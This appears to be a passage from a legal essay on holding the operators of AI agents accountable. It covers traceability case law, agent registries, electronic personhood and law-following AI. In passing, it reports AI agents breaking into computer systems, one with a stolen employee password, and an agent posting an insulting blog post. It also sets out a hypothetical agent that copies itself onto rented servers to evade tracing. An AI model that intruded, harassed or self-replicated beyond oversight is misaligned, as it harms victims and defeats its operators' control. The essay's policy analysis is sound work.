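In Europe, a government that makes wrongdoers impossible to identify can itself breach the victim's rights. In 1999, an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Finnish dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It linked to his picture and said he wanted an intimate relationship. The boy found out when a man emailed him suggesting that they meet. The internet provider knew which customer had posted it but refused to tell the police. The Finnish courts held that they could not order it to do so because the law protected users' confidentiality for this type of offence.

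In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had breached the boy's right to respect for his private life. The court said that the confidentiality of internet users is important but must sometimes give way to preventing crime and protecting others. Finland argued that the boy could have sought damages from the company running the site, but the court did not think this was enough, because he needed a way to have the actual offender identified and brought to justice. By the same reasoning, a compensation fund alone might not satisfy a state's duties to victims of serious AI attacks.

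Even if Shambaugh lived in Europe, the judgment would help him less than it helped the boy. The court stressed that the advertisement had exposed a child to paedophiles, and an insulting blog post about an adult is far less serious. Also, in the Finnish case the name existed but the law kept it secret. The court did not say that states must ensure that someone always has a name on file.

### Registering agents

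Several groups want to make it possible to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it. Current technical standards let one computer check that an agent has permission to connect, but they do not establish who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues, who point out this gap, propose an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Organisations would have reason to admit only registered agents, and cancelling a registration would end an agent's authority to act. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes a more modest project called the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched on 10 November. It is meant to let others check who is behind an agent, roughly as domain names and security certificates do for websites.

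A registry could have helped in February. Matplotlib could have refused contributions from unregistered agents, and if MJ Rathbun had been registered, a judge could have ordered the registry to name its operator. The public would not need to see the name. The Strasbourg court held in *Benedik v Slovenia* (2018) that police breached a man's privacy by identifying the person behind an internet address without a court order, so a European registry would probably need a similar safeguard.

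Registration would be much less useful against break-ins. When the wholesaler's agent logged into the carrier's system with an employee's password, it looked like that employee, and a registration number can't identify anyone if the agent never shows it. Registration therefore works best for agents that deal openly with others, just as number plates help trace careless drivers but not thieves who have swapped the plates.

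An agent that copies itself would be even harder to trace. Lopez imagines one called Lucy that opens a cryptocurrency wallet only it can control, rents a server and copies itself onto it. The copy could run unregistered or use the original's registration number, so one number might cover thousands of agents in different countries. Cancelling that number would stop only the agents that depend on services that check registrations. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, says nobody has yet documented such a system. But Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic study from October, which found that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They fear that unregistered agents of this kind could destabilise economies.

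The copies would still need computing power and money, so making the companies that rent out servers check who their customers are may be more effective. The law could also refuse to treat any agent as ownerless. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A similar rule for agents would keep the last operator liable for every copy and remove the temptation to disown an agent once it becomes a problem. Victims would still have to find that operator, who might be bankrupt or dead.

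### Could the AI itself be responsible?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the more radical step of eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies have people who represent and direct them.

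The more basic problem is that an AI agent has only the money someone gives it. Suppose a developer makes its agent an electronic person with a fund of €100,000, and the agent does €5 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims lose €4.9 million and the developer risks no more than it put into the fund, which would give it a strong reason to keep the fund small. If the developer is also liable, the victims gain little from the agent's new status unless the developer is insolvent or unknown. Compulsory insurance could pay them just as well without making the agent a legal person.

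Personhood could also protect a company's reputation. In experiments that Danaher cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more autonomously, so a developer already has something to gain from presenting its agent as an independent character. The European Parliament gave up the idea of personhood in 2020. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter.

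Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think the choice between person and object is too crude. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could face sanctions even if it had no vote and nobody believed it was conscious. They focus mainly on agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and outlast their owners. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay the people it harmed. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

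Under this proposal, victims would receive whatever the agent had earned, which might be a large sum or nothing. Losing its funds would stop an agent that needs to pay rent, but would deter it beforehand only if it could predict the loss and had been trained to avoid it. The proposal is less likely to shield companies than the 2017 idea, as long as it excludes agents with a known owner. That matters because most of the people behind the proposal work at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

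Probably none of this requires personhood, though. Alexander and colleagues explain that suing a ship or a cargo of wine lets a court decide what happens to the property when the owner is absent or unknown, without making the property responsible for anything. In 2020 the American government used this kind of action in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* to claim a fortune in cryptocurrency connected with the online black market Silk Road. Nobody had to treat the bitcoin as a person, but the government did need the digital key, which a hacker had handed over. An AI agent that held its own key might not hand it over.

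A third proposal would impose legal duties directly on AI systems without giving them rights or treating them as persons. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws and refuse orders to break them. They worry about agents that act like henchmen, committing crimes for someone who has legal immunity or can't be caught.

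The agent would have no money to pay anyone, so victims would still depend on the people and companies around it. It also would not fear punishment, so any deterrence would have to come from rules requiring developers to show that an agent obeys the law before they deploy it. Training does not guarantee that an agent will obey the law, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite being trained not to do such things.

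Even so, such duties might help victims more than personhood would, because they could remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability. But lawmakers might instead excuse any company whose agent had passed a law-following test. Burgess imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and later as a responsible individual. He would extend responsibility to agents once tracing a human becomes impractical. Under that rule, a company could gain from keeping poor records, because poor records alone can make tracing impractical.
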